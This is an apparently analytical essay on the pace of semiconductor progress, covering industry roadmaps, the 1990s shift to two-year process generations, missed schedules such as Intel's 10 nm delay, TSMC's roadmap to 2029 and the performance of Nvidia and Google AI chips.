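The average is smooth only if the firms upgrade at different times. If all four upgraded in the same year, the average would be flat for three years and then quadruple, just like each firm. A shared timetable can therefore make an industry's progress less smooth by aligning the steps. The plot of all transistors shipped that Moore described in 2006 is smooth, but this doesn't rule out a shared timetable, because factories keep making older chips after a new generation arrives.

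Averaging also fails to produce a smooth curve when one firm dominates. If firm A has 70% of sales and the other three firms have 10% each, the sales-weighted average rises by a factor of 2.6 in the year that A upgrades and by 12% to 19% in each of the other three years.

A trend in records can jump even when the underlying technology improves gradually. Grace's example is the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further year by year, but they didn't affect this record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did, in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. A new kind of chip could cause a similar jump if it improved for years in some niche and then became good enough for general use.

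Whether the evidence fits a smooth exponential or a series of steps depends on the level being measured. Single products and single firms improve in steps, but the total for many firms can be close to a smooth curve unless they upgrade together or one of them dominates. Steps therefore matter most when forecasting what one company will have in a particular year.

Steps matter less as the forecast gets longer. If a product improves 4x every four years, a smooth curve drawn through the upgrades is never more than 4x too high, whether it forecasts three years ahead or 30. But the error from a wrong growth rate keeps growing. If the true doubling time is three years, a forecast based on doubling every two years will be too high by a factor of 1.4 after three years and 16 after 24.

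## Could the industry have moved faster than its schedule?

An industry with slack should be able to speed up without a scientific breakthrough. Chipmakers appear to have done this in the 1990s, when they cut the time between process generations from about three years to two. This is the best evidence that the old pace was slower than it had to be, but several other things changed in the same years.

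### From three years to two

In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, the economist Flamm (2004) compares the roadmaps with what chipmakers did. Factories had long adopted a new generation of lithography about every three years, and the 1994 roadmap assumed they would continue to do so.

| Generation | What the latest roadmap called for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **250 nm** | 1998 (1994 edition) | 1997 |
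| **180 nm** | Two years after 250 nm (1997 edition) | 1999 |
| **130 nm** | A return to a longer interval (1999 edition) | 2001 |

Chipmakers beat the published timetable in two of the three cases. The 1997 edition of the roadmap adopted a two-year interval only after they had achieved one, and they ignored the slower schedule in the 1999 edition. The roadmap therefore seems to have recorded the acceleration rather than caused it, at least at first.

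The evidence that 250 nm arrived early is weaker than it looks, because the ITRS later applied a stricter test and moved that generation to 1998, the year the 1994 roadmap had called for. But if 350 nm arrived in 1995 and 130 nm in 2001, three generations took six years, an average of two years each, regardless of the dates in between. Later estimates of when the shift to two-year generations began range from 1993 to 1998, though few people doubt that it happened.

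A defender of the expectations view could reply that firms' real expectations differed from the published roadmap. Flamm thinks it possible that when a large group of chipmakers announced specific new targets, their suppliers had good reason to expect a shorter cycle, and so shortened it. He also thinks it may be impossible to establish how much this mattered. But if defenders can say that firms expected something else whenever the roadmap turns out wrong, the roadmap cannot be used to test their theory.

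### SEMATECH and foreign competition

SEMATECH was a research consortium that the US government and American chipmakers set up in 1987, after Japanese firms had overtaken the chipmakers. *Government as Network Catalyst* (Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues, 2019) reports that it began with 14 firms that had about 80% of American chip-making capacity. The Defense Department contributed $100 million a year, which the members matched. In 1992, after a change of chief executive, SEMATECH adopted a plan that put new emphasis on shortening the time between chip generations.

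The subsidy alone explains the acceleration poorly. Generations kept arriving every three years for most of the time the government was paying, and the two-year pace continued after it stopped in 1996. The earlier money could still have contributed, since research takes years to reach a factory. The change of target in 1992 fits the timing better, because firms would have needed several years to prepare for a faster generation.

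The timing is also consistent with competition. By the mid-1990s Korean firms were major chipmakers and Taiwanese firms were growing quickly. Flamm calls faster adoption of new technology a logical response. Japanese chipmakers formed a research consortium, SELETE, partly on SEMATECH's model, and Korea's Samsung joined it. As in the coordination game, a second group of firms backed by a consortium made it riskier for the first group to wait for a late date.

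Both the competition and the new-target explanations imply that the industry had slack in the early 1990s. On either account, firms could have moved sooner but had too little reason to, or could not count on their suppliers to move with them. There would have been no slack if the technology had simply become easier to develop, or if the faster pace had required a large increase in research spending.

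### What prices add

Chip prices also fell much faster in the late 1990s, and people often treat this as a measure of how much the technology sped up. Flamm estimated how much of the fall the shorter interval could explain. Leaving out packaging, the cost of one component is

cost per unit of silicon area × chip area / components per chip.

In his calculation, silicon costs the same per unit of area throughout, and each generation of memory chip holds four times as many components as the last. Shrinking halves the area of each component, so on its own it would double the size of the chip, but designers saved enough additional space that memory chips grew only about 1.4x. The cost per component therefore fell to 1.4/4, or 35%, of its previous value each generation. The table gives the yearly fall in cost under different assumptions.

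| Growth in chip area per generation | One generation every three years | One every two years |
|---|---|---|
| **2x (shrinking alone)** | 21% | 29% |
| **1.4x (the historical figure for memory)** | 30% | 41% |
| **None** | 37% | 50% |

Prices fell about 30% a year from 1974 to 1995, as the calculation predicts. But from late 1995 memory prices fell 64% a year for three years, and the prices of Intel's processors fell 62% a year for four. An increase from 30% to 41% explains less than a third of that acceleration on a logarithmic scale.

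Most of the rest was probably temporary. For example, memory prices fell only 12% a year from 1991 to 1995, when demand for personal computers was booming, but about 38% a year over the whole period from 1991 to 1998, which is close to what a two-year interval predicts. In *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, Aizcorbe (2002) found that Intel's markups on processors shrank substantially. A smaller markup makes computing cheaper but does not bring the next generation any sooner.

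Prices are a poor guide to the pace of technology over other periods too. Memory prices fell 40% a year from 1975 to 1985 and 20% a year from 1985 to 1994, although new generations arrived about every three years throughout. The decline in chip prices slowed again after 2001, while the industry kept to its two-year interval until at least 2004.

Measurement error adds to the problem. Official price indexes usually follow the price of the same chip model over time, so they can miss progress that arrives as a better model at the old price. The World Economic Forum's *How fast are semiconductor prices falling?* (2015) reports that the economists Byrne, Oliner and Sichel judged this method unsuitable for processors, after the official index had almost stopped falling while the chips kept improving. Their criticism concerns a later period, when the index understated progress. The processor figures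 for the 1990s have a different weakness, because Flamm had to compare one kind of index that ran up to 1994 with another that started in 1993. These problems do not affect the dates of the process generations, which do not depend on prices.

Cutting the interval from three years to two raised annual density growth from 26% to 41%. If only expectations had changed, the industry had been wasting one year in every three. This is an upper estimate, because competition and research had also changed by the time the interval fell.

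Shrinking components faster also did not necessarily make the number per chip grow faster. Around 2000 the roadmaps proposed quadrupling the capacity of memory chips every four years instead of every three, which would slow growth from 59% to 41% a year. Shrinking on a two-year interval provides 41% by itself, so the planners were no longer counting on larger chips or cleverer designs for extra growth.

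### The 64-kilobit memory chip

The American firms that tried to get ahead with the 64-kilobit memory chip ended up late. In Mollick's account, they used it to try out designs and manufacturing techniques they would need for the next generation, the 256-kilobit chip. Almost all ran into unexpected problems. Japanese firms instead upgraded their 16-kilobit designs and sold the result while they worked on a more advanced version.

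The Japanese firms had been well behind a few years earlier. From 1976 to 1979 their government ran a joint research programme with five electronics companies and paid about $250 million, or 40% of the cost. The programme improved their manufacturing enough for them to compete on a standard product. Most American firms reached the market almost two years after the Japanese firms, although Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up by hurriedly redesigning their chips at enormous expense. By 1983 Japanese firms had three quarters of the world market for this type of memory.

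Mollick concludes that firms could go neither slower nor faster than the curve. Memory chips from different makers were close substitutes, and production costs fell quickly as output rose. The first firms to sell a new generation could expand production and cut their prices, and a late firm had to match those prices while its own costs were still high. A firm that tried to jump ahead took on more technical risk, and if the new techniques caused delays, it ended up in the same position as a slow firm.

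The argument against going slower is convincing. Before there was foreign competition, a few American firms with the same technical problem could delay a whole generation, because nobody else could supply enough chips. If the usual three years between generations had stretched to nearly five, capacity would have grown about 32% a year over that generation instead of 59%. Competition from firms that used a different approach prevented that delay.

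The argument against going faster is weaker. By Mollick's own reasoning about costs, a firm that brought out a good 64-kilobit chip a year early would have made a lot of money. The American firms had engineering problems, which their rivals' expectations did not cause. The case therefore suggests that a single firm had little slack at the time, at least if it relied on untried techniques. It is much weaker evidence of how fast the industry could have gone if chipmakers and suppliers had all prepared for an earlier date, as they may have done in the 1990s.

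The redesigns at Motorola and Texas Instruments also give some support to the spending view, since both firms spent money to make up lost time. But they were catching up with a chip that others had already shown to be possible, which is easier than being first.

### What faster engineers would do

Neither historical case shows how the pace would change if engineers worked much faster. Yudkowsky (2013) considers this question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an essay on how quickly AI might improve itself. He argues that the time between chip generations should depend on how much thinking engineers do rather than on calendar time, so chips should improve faster if engineers thought faster.

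He gives a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months with human engineers, and that the engineers then become programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers are now twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, then four and a half, and the total never exceeds

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months.

In continuous form, y is the time the engineers experience and e^y is the speed of their computers. If they think at that speed, dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(c − t), where c depends on the starting speed, so computing speed is 1/(c − t) and becomes infinite at time c.

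Yudkowsky uses this scenario only to argue that progress would be well above the old trend. He does not believe the scenario itself as a forecast, since physical limits would intervene. Ray Kurzweil had suggested to him that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became more capable, which would leave the trend unchanged. Yudkowsky replied that this would be a strange coincidence.

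The figures from Bloom and colleagues support him here. To cancel out the faster engineers, each doubling would have to take twice as much work as the last. An 18-fold rise in research effort over 43 years implies that each took only about 14% more. With that increase, the series becomes 18, 10.3, 5.8 and so on, and adds up to about 42 months instead of 36. The comparison is rough because Bloom and colleagues measured spending on many researchers working in parallel, and their total includes equipment that would not speed up with the engineers.

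The more serious objection is that fast-thinking engineers would still have to wait for equipment and slow experiments, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He notes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are short of researchers' time, whereas astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments. By that test, faster engineers would help chip research least where test wafers wait for machines that already run day and night. He also now thinks that Moore's law would matter little to a self-improving AI, which could improve faster by using better algorithms and more of the existing chips than by waiting for new factories.

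Yudkowsky notes that Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research, so it could have doubled its research staff, though not easily, but it did not do this to bring out chips twice as fast. He infers that many discoveries have to come one after another, so extra researchers are a poor substitute for faster ones. If shared expectations set the pace, Intel had another reason not to hire more researchers, since it would have gained little from finishing a chip before its suppliers had the tools to make it. In a footnote, Yudkowsky raises a similar possibility, that Intel adjusted its research budget to keep to the pace the industry expected while the real difficulty of progress rose and fell. He thought that people at Intel could confirm or refute this, but he did not know how to check it from published data.

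### Does simulation limit the pace?

Some people who debated these ideas online proposed simulation as a bottleneck. Engineers simulate each new chip on current-generation computers to find errors before they pay to manufacture it. If the simulations take most of the development time, faster thinking would not help much, and the pace would depend on the computers available.

One version of this claim is clearly true. Nobody could have checked a chip with billions of transistors on the computers of ten years earlier. This shows that engineers need up-to-date computers, but not that they would finish sooner if they had twice as many.

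A sceptic in the discussion argued that simulation could not explain Moore's law, whether or not engineers can divide the work between machines. If they cannot, each simulation has to run step by step on one fast processor, and Moore's law should have stalled when processor clock speeds stopped rising, but it did not. If they can, Intel could have bought more computers and moved faster than Moore's law, but there was little sign that it was spending heavily to do so.

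The other side replied that chip companies had bought just enough computing power to stay on schedule, because spending more would have been wasteful when equipment twice as fast would be on sale in a year or two. One participant, who called Moore's law a shared business plan, compared this to large software projects, where programmers spend part of the day waiting for their code to compile. He also said that Nvidia relied on expensive machines built to emulate its chips before manufacture.

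The sceptic pointed out that this reply concedes the main point. If a company could speed up its simulations but chooses not to because it is already on schedule, then its pace is limited by the schedule rather than the simulations. This seems right, although it depends on guesses about Intel's costs that nobody in the discussion could check. Faster simulation might also have cost more than any firm could recover, in which case the industry could not have profitably moved faster.

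### If AI speeds up chip design

The sceptic also gave an example in which the human part of the work disappears. If each year of progress requires one month of computing, removing the other 11 months makes progress 12 times as fast. The result depends almost entirely on how much of the work is thinking. The table applies the same reasoning to a generation that takes 24 months, assuming that everything except thinking takes as long as before.

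| Time spent on thinking | Thinking 2x as fast | Thinking 10x as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **22 of 24 months** | 13 months | 4.2 months | 2 months |
| **12 of 24 months** | 18 months | 13.2 months | 12 months |
| **6 of 24 months** | 21 months | 18.6 months | 18 months |

These figures assume that firms launch as soon as they are ready. If firms instead keep to a shared schedule that has slack, AI would at first save them money rather than time. A chip designer that needs half as many engineer-hours to meet the same date can cut its research budget or spend the difference on a better chip. In the coordination game, a faster designer would still have to wait for the lithography machine and the coating.

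An industry that could already move faster than its schedule might respond less to AI than one already moving as fast as it can, at least until a company moves ahead of the schedule. AI could make that more likely by lowering the cost of moving early, especially if toolmakers and materials firms benefited as well as chip designers. Designers can also release new chips more often on an existing manufacturing process, so chip releases could speed up even if new process generations did not. Nvidia's move to yearly releases is a possible example.

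If the industry could again cut the interval between process generations by a third, from 24 months to 16, density would grow about 68% a year instead of 41%. But the slack of the early 1990s is weak evidence that as much slack exists today, because the move to a two-year interval may have used up most of it. If so, AI would bring the next generation forward only if it shortened whichever step takes longest, which could well be building and testing new equipment.

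## What happened when the schedule could not be met

An industry can make up for a late step by bringing the next one forward only if it was not already going as fast as it could. Whether it catches up matters a great deal to forecasters. Suppose density has been doubling every two years and one generation arrives two years late. If the industry catches up, the old trend line is soon accurate again. If every later generation takes the usual two years, the line stays too high by a factor of two. If growth instead falls permanently, say from 41% a year to 20%, the line is about five times too high after ten years.

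### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second, measured in gigahertz (GHz, billions per second). Until 2000, ITRS planners assumed that clock speed would double with each process generation. Faster transistors, a benefit of Dennard scaling, supplied about 1.4x, and designers supplied the other 1.4x by dividing the processor's work into shorter steps. From 2001 the planners expected the gains from shorter steps to run out, partly because handing results from one step to the next also takes time. They still expected faster transistors to raise clock speed by about 17% a year.

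The forecasts had been good until then. The 1999 roadmap forecast 2.1 GHz for 2001, and chipmakers were reaching that speed, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001). The 2001 edition, whose figures appear in Kahng (2002), forecast 4.0 GHz for 2004, and Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz by the end of that year. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version, and Friedman and Hanbicki note in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021) that clock speeds levelled off in about 2005. The table compares the 2001 forecast with the lower one in ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007).

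| Year | Forecast made in 2001 | Forecast made in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| **2007** | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz |
| **2010** | 11.5 GHz | 5.9 GHz |
| **2013** | 19.3 GHz | 7.3 GHz |
| **2016** | 28.8 GHz | 9.2 GHz |
| **2022** | – | 14.3 GHz |

Even the second forecast was far too high. The fastest desktop processors on sale in 2022 peaked at just under 6 GHz.

Heat limited clock speeds. Chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage as fast as Dennard's rules require, because a transistor designed for a very low voltage never switches off completely, and the leaking current wastes power. The 2007 ITRS projected that the supply voltage of fast processors would fall only about 40% by 2022, from 1.1 to 0.65 volts, while the spacing of the wires would fall by more than 80%. It cut the projected growth in clock speed to 8% a year to keep each chip within 200 watts, its estimate of the most that was affordable.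 Faster chips ran hotter for physical reasons, but cost set the limit on how much heat was acceptable. Coordination had little to do with the slowdown, since chipmakers were not waiting for a supplier.

This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the expectations view, because the industry published a target for clock speed for years and the target did not produce that speed. A defender could reply that these were targets rather than predictions, and that some insiders never believed them. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, a conference paper from Intel (Gelsinger, 2001), warned of "fundamental power limitations". ITRS (2001) also warned that it would be hard to maintain historical performance gains through better technology alone. But the 2005 edition of the ITRS still had clock speed growing 17% a year through 2022, although speeds had already stalled, so the planners were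 slow to give up the old trend.

Chipmakers used their extra transistors to put more processor cores on each chip. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) had already assumed several cores per chip, with the number doubling every generation. Seven cores at 4 GHz can take as many steps per second as one core at 28 GHz, roughly the clock speed once expected for 2016. But if a tenth of the work has to be done one step at a time, the seven cores are only about 4.4 times as fast as a single 4 GHz core.

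Clock speed never returned to its earlier trend, but the timetable for shrinking transistors remained in place. Both the 2001 and 2007 editions gave 2010, 2013 and 2016 as the dates for half-pitches of 45, 32 and 22 nm. A forecast that treated "computer speed" as a single trend would have been badly wrong after 2004, though the change would have had little effect on a forecast of transistor density.

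### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

The wavelength of the light in a lithography machine limits how fine a pattern the machine can print in one exposure. For years the most advanced machines used 193 nm ultraviolet light. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. In the early 2000s Intel expected to be using EUV in production by the end of the decade, but chipmakers did not use it in volume production until about 2019.

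The difficulties were physical, though engineers eventually overcame them with time and money. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines must operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. For years the light sources were also too weak to print wafers at an economical speed.

Meanwhile, chipmakers got finer patterns from the older machines by printing a single layer in several exposures, each of which adds lines between the existing ones. Some features on Intel's 10 nm process took up to six exposures, according to *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018). Every extra exposure takes time, requires another mask (the stencil that carries the pattern) and adds a chance of error. If, for illustration, each exposure ruined 2% of the chips, ten layers with one exposure each would leave 82% of the chips working, while six exposures per layer would leave only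 30%.

EUV's late arrival made new process generations more expensive and riskier but didn't stop them, because chipmakers had a substitute. The same may happen with High-NA EUV, a newer version whose optics gather light from a wider angle to print finer lines. Intel plans to use it from 2027 or 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and others, has no plans to use it through 2029, and one of its executives called it "very, very expensive". Forecasters who assume a process generation has to wait for its planned tool may therefore predict too late a date for it.

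### Intel's 10 nm process

Extending the use of the older machines contributed to what Shilov calls the hardest transition in Intel's history. Intel started producing a new generation every two years from 180 nm in 1999 to 22 nm in 2011. Its 14 nm process took three years, and Intel then repeatedly delayed 10 nm.

| When Intel gave the date | When it expected volume production |
|---|---|
| **Original plan** | Second half of 2016 |
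| **July 2015** | Second half of 2017 |
| **Before April 2018** | Second half of 2018 |
| **April 2018** | 2019 |

In mid-2018 Intel narrowed its target to having products out for the 2019 holiday season (Wan 2018, *Intel Stuck With Ageing 14nm For Another Year*). Laptops with the new processors reached shops in late 2019, about three years after the original date.

Intel missed the schedule partly because it aimed to raise density 2.7x instead of the usual 2x. Based on the dimensions in Mistry (2017), a set of Intel slides, making the basic blocks of circuitry shorter and placing the transistors' gates closer together accounts for about 1.9x. The rest had to come from new features, such as putting electrical contacts directly on top of the gates. Brian Krzanich, Intel's chief executive, later admitted that the company "bit off a little too much", according to Warp2Search's *Intel outlines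 its struggles with 10-nm chip production*.

The staircase model may explain this ambition. On a path that doubles every two years, a 2.7x step is due about 2.9 years after the last one. Intel had started 14 nm production in 2014, so a 2.7x gain in 2017 would have given growth of 39% a year, almost the old rate of 41%. A firm that follows an expected path should take larger steps when its generations start taking longer, and Krzanich said in 2015 that the interval had already stretched to about two and a half years, according to Computerworld. But the larger step was also harder to make, and it took until 2019, so growth was only about 22% a year.

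eWeek's *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017* reported that in 2015 Krzanich expected Intel to keep "roughly the same leadership position". But when Intel announced its 10 nm delay in 2018, TSMC was starting high-volume production of its 7 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*. Intel's 10 nm and TSMC's 7 nm processes had similar densities. If those densities are treated as equal, the best available density grew about 28% a year from 2014 to 2018, so the industry lost less time than Intel did.

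TSMC took a step of this size with the same generation of lithography machines, so neither physics nor missing equipment made it impossible. Intel's delay came mainly from its own design choices and the engineering problems they caused. Intel did not catch up afterwards. Its next process, originally due in 2021, reached volume production in 2023.

Whether a step counts as missed can depend on whose forecast is used. Intel's 10 nm process has a minimum wire spacing of 36 nm, or a half-pitch of 18 nm, which the ITRS, the industry's roadmap, had scheduled in 2007 for 2018. Intel originally planned to deliver the process about two years before that date and delivered it about a year after. It was therefore about three years behind its own plan but only about a year behind the industry's.

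### Hard disks and larger wafers

Hard disks had been improving even faster than chips, and the ITRS assumed in 2001 that their density would grow 60% a year. The rate was well under 20% for most of the 2010s. Density grows 110-fold in ten years at 60% a year, but only fourfold at 15%.

The main obstacle was physical. A disk stores each bit in a group of magnetic grains, and if the grains are too small, ordinary warmth can flip their magnetisation and erase the data. Makers can use a more stable material, but it is harder for the disk's write head to magnetise. The proposed solution was to heat each spot briefly with a laser during writing, but these drives did not sell in large numbers until the 2020s. Weak demand probably slowed progress too, because flash memory was replacing disks in laptops, leaving drive makers with a smaller market to fund research. Density has not returned to its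 earlier trend line, and would need many years of unusually fast growth to do so.

Larger wafers are a clearer example of a failure of cost and coordination. Chipmakers had moved to a larger wafer about every 9 to 11 years, since more chips per wafer made each one cheaper. In ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005), the planners scheduled the move from 300 mm to 450 mm wafers for 2012 instead of 2015 because they wanted the savings to keep pace with Moore's law, though they acknowledged that the industry was already several years behind that date. They estimated that the move would cost at least several tens of billions of dollars, and thought that firms would first have to agree on standards, timing and who would pay.

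Chipmakers never moved to 450 mm wafers, and leading factories still use 300 mm ones. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so a chipmaker might need fewer machines for the same output. That would save the chipmaker money but reduce sales for the toolmakers, who would have had to develop the new machines. The firms in the coordination game all gained from an earlier launch, but toolmakers had good reason not to take part, and publishing an earlier date did not change that.

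These cases suggest that forecasters should not expect a quick return to the old trend. Clock speed, disk density and Intel all stayed behind schedule. How much to lower the forecast depends on which firms fell behind. If one firm is late and a rival is not, as with Intel and TSMC, the delay is weak evidence about the industry's growth rate. When every maker stalls at about the same time, as processor and disk makers did, a physical limit is more likely, and the forecaster should lower the growth rate as well as the starting level.

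### How the schedule outlived the shrink

In 2014 the ITRS announced that it would reorganise its 17 working groups around seven topics, only one of which, "More Moore", was about continued shrinking. It issued its last roadmap in 2016, and that year the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, began a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. With so few firms left at the leading edge, suppliers could learn dates directly from their main customers, so they probably had less need of a public timetable.

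The roadmap's requirements had been loosening for years. When the ITRS surveyed manufacturers for the 2005 edition, almost none could control the length of a transistor's gate to within 10%, as the previous edition required. The planners relaxed this to 12%, because factories could evidently make chips economically with the larger error. According to Allan (2010), a presentation on the roadmap, the planners also broadened what they counted as scaling. Besides smaller parts, they now included "equivalent scaling", or gains from new materials and three-dimensional transistors, and "design equivalent scaling", or gains from better design, such as putting several cores on a chip.

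This change was reasonable, since customers want faster and cheaper chips and don't care how long the gates are. But it also made it harder to tell whether the industry was still on schedule. Friedman and Hanbicki complain that someone can always find a sense in which Moore's law still holds, so nobody can test it. This is a fair criticism of the slogan but too broad for the roadmaps, whose individual rows are easy to test, and the row for clock speed plainly failed.

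The names of process generations followed the schedule even more closely than the chips did. Naffziger (2006) includes a timetable with a new generation every two years, from 90 nm in 2004 to 16 nm in 2014 and 8 nm in 2018. Intel's "14 nanometre" process arrived in 2014, and TSMC's "7 nanometre" process in 2018. But by then the names no longer corresponded to any measured dimension. Intel started making "22 nanometre" chips in 2011, five years before the ITRS expected a half-pitch of 22 nm.

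Between 2004 and 2020, the number in the name of the newest chip generation fell 18-fold, from 90 to 5. The half-pitch of the wires fell only fivefold, from 90 nm to 18 nm in "5 nanometre" chips. If density rose with the square of the reduction in size, it would have increased 324-fold based on the names, but 25-fold based on the half-pitch. The actual gain was between the two, because designers also packed circuits more efficiently.

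### TSMC's timetable to 2029

Since the ITRS ended, the timetables that matter most are those of individual manufacturers, above all TSMC's. *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the latest version, from a company event in Munich in November 2026. The table combines this version with TSMC's April announcement (TSMC, 2026) and the density figures that Tom's Hardware collected.

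| Process | Volume production | Gain in density |
|---|---|---|
| **N2** | Late 2025 (delivered) | About 1.15x over N3E |
| **A16** | Around the end of 2026 | 1.07x to 1.10x over N2P, an improved N2 |
| **N2U** | 2028 | 1.02x to 1.03x over N2P, for logic only |
| **A14** | 2028 | 1.2x over N2 |
| **A13** | 2029 | About 1.06x over A14 |
| **A12** | 2029 | Not published |

TSMC has kept to these dates fairly well so far. Jacobs reports in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that N2 entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, as planned. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* that A14 is also on schedule, with trial production in 2027.

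TSMC's A16 manufacturing process could be on time even if buyers have to wait another year for chips. In October 2025 TSMC expected volume production in the second half of 2026. In April 2026 it moved A16 to 2027 on its roadmap, explaining that the process would be ready in 2026 but that customers would decide when to start. By November it expected volume production to begin around the end of the year, with the first chips about a year later, which is the more useful date for forecasting computing power.

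TSMC now releases processes for phones and personal computers every year and processes for AI and other high-performance chips every two years. It can keep the yearly schedule partly because some of the steps are very small. The A13 process, for example, shrinks A14's dimensions by only about 3%, so customers can reuse their designs with little extra work.

The schedule has survived, but even the full steps are much smaller than they used to be. N2 stands for 2 nm and A14 for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm, so the names still shrink by the traditional factor of 0.7, which used to mean a doubling of density. TSMC puts the gain at 1.2x for a typical mix of circuits, and Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* reports a newer slide that gives 1.25x over N2P. The two processes are about two and a half years apart, so density is growing about 7% to 9% a year, which doubles it every eight to ten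 years.

Density is no longer the only important measure. Power use matters more when heat limits a chip, and A14 uses 25% to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed. TSMC expects the energy efficiency of circuits for high-performance computing to rise by a factor of 2.3 between N3P, which entered production in 2024, and A12 in 2029. That is about 18% a year, although part of the gain comes from better circuit design.

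On-chip memory is a partial exception to the trend towards smaller steps. Its density rose only 6% from N5 to N3E and 11% from N3E to N2, but TSMC expects a gain of 28% with A14, according to Hardwareluxx.

Higher density may also no longer make transistors much cheaper. 凤凰网 reports that wafer prices could rise by up to 20% in 2027. If a wafer costs 20% more and holds 20% more transistors, each transistor costs the same as before. This comparison is rough because the price rise is not specific to A14. However, Moore's original argument for shrinking transistors depended on the cost of a given area of silicon staying about the same.

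## AI chips: product generations and the price of computation

TSMC expects its next full process generation to raise density by only about 20%, but the AI chips it makes for Nvidia have recently become two to three times as fast with each generation. Nvidia used to release a new data-centre chip about every two years, but in 2023 and 2024 it began promising one every year. This makes AI chips a useful test of whether a faster timetable produces faster progress.

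### The generations

The table lists Nvidia's chips since 2020, with Google's TPUs for comparison. It gives speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, which all these chips support, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. A chip with too little bandwidth spends much of its time waiting for data.

| Chip | Launched | First volume sales | 16-bit speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) | Price |
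|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A100** | May 2020 | Mid-2020 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 400 | $12,000 |
| **H100** | March 2022 | Aug–Oct 2022 | 0.99 | 3.35 | 700 | $30,000 (2023) |
| **GB200 (Blackwell)** | March 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | 2.5 | 8 | 1,200 | $37,000 |
| **GB300 (Blackwell Ultra)** | March 2025 | Apr–Jun 2025 | 2.5 | 8 | 1,400 | $42,000 |
| **Rubin** | January 2026 | Aug–Oct 2026 | 4.0 | 19.2 | – | – |
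| **TPU v4** | May 2021 | – | 0.28 | 1.2 | – | – |
| **TPU v5p** | December 2023 | – | 0.46 | 2.8 | – | – |
| **TPU v6e** | May 2024 | Jul–Sep 2024 | 0.92 | 1.6 | – | $4,100 (cost to Google) |
| **TPU v7** | April 2025 | – | 2.3 | 7.4 | – | – |

The speeds, bandwidths and power ratings are the makers' specifications, including those on Nvidia's product page for Rubin. The H100 prices come from Epoch AI, and the other prices are inferred from its figures for performance per dollar. The H100's sales date is also inferred, because August to October 2025 was its generation's 13th quarter of sales, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's results, which puts the first in August to October 2022.

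The next table gives the size of each step, with the equivalent annual growth in brackets. The time between generations is measured between the midpoints of their first sales periods.

| Step | Wait | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A100 to H100** | 2.25 years | 3.2x (67%) | 3.2x (67%) | 2.2x (41%) |
| **H100 to GB200** | 2.2 years | 2.5x (53%) | 2.5x (53%) | 2.4x (49%) |
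| **GB200 to GB300** | 0.5 years | None | None | None |
| **GB300 to Rubin** | 1.3 years | 1.6x (42%) | 3.5x (156%) | 2.4x (93%) |
| **GB200 to Rubin** | 1.8 years | 1.6x (29%) | 3.5x (98%) | 2.4x (61%) |

Some of the extra speed comes from using more power. The GB200 is 2.5x as fast as the H100 but draws 1.7x as much power, so it does only about 1.5x as much work per watt.

Google's and Nvidia's chips have both become about 1.7x as fast each year, on average. Google's TPU v7 is 8.4x as fast as the v4, announced 3.9 years earlier, and Nvidia's GB200 is 8.0x as fast as the A100, announced 3.8 years earlier. Google's gains were very uneven, at 1.2x a year from v4 to v5p and 3.3x a year from v5p to v7.

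This agreement is some evidence against the idea that Nvidia's public timetable sets the rate, because Google does not publish its chips' release dates years ahead. The technology view explains it easily, since both companies use TSMC's processes and buy memory from the same few firms. The spending view could explain it too, because both companies' budgets have grown quickly.

### False steps

Nvidia launched the GB200 with an advertised speed of 20×10^15 operations a second, about 20 times the H100's 16-bit speed. Most of that apparent gain comes from a change in which operations Nvidia counted.

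| Source of the apparent gain | Factor | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit** | 4x | A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, too few for some calculations |
| **Sparsity** | 2x | The chip skips zeros, so half the numbers must be zero in a fixed pattern |
| **Two dies in one package** | 2x | The buyer pays for, powers and cools both pieces of silicon |
| **Faster dies** | 1.26x | – |

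A die is one piece of silicon, and a package is the finished unit that holds one or more dies and their memory. Nvidia has used "GPU" for both, so a forecaster who counts GPUs can be wrong by a factor of two.

Epoch AI multiplies operations by bits to correct for shorter numbers, but this works only if halving their length doubles the speed. The GB300 is three times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so by this measure it delivers 1.3 times as much per dollar as the GB200. But its 16-bit and 8-bit speeds are no higher than the GB200's and it costs more, so it delivers about 12% less 16-bit speed per dollar.

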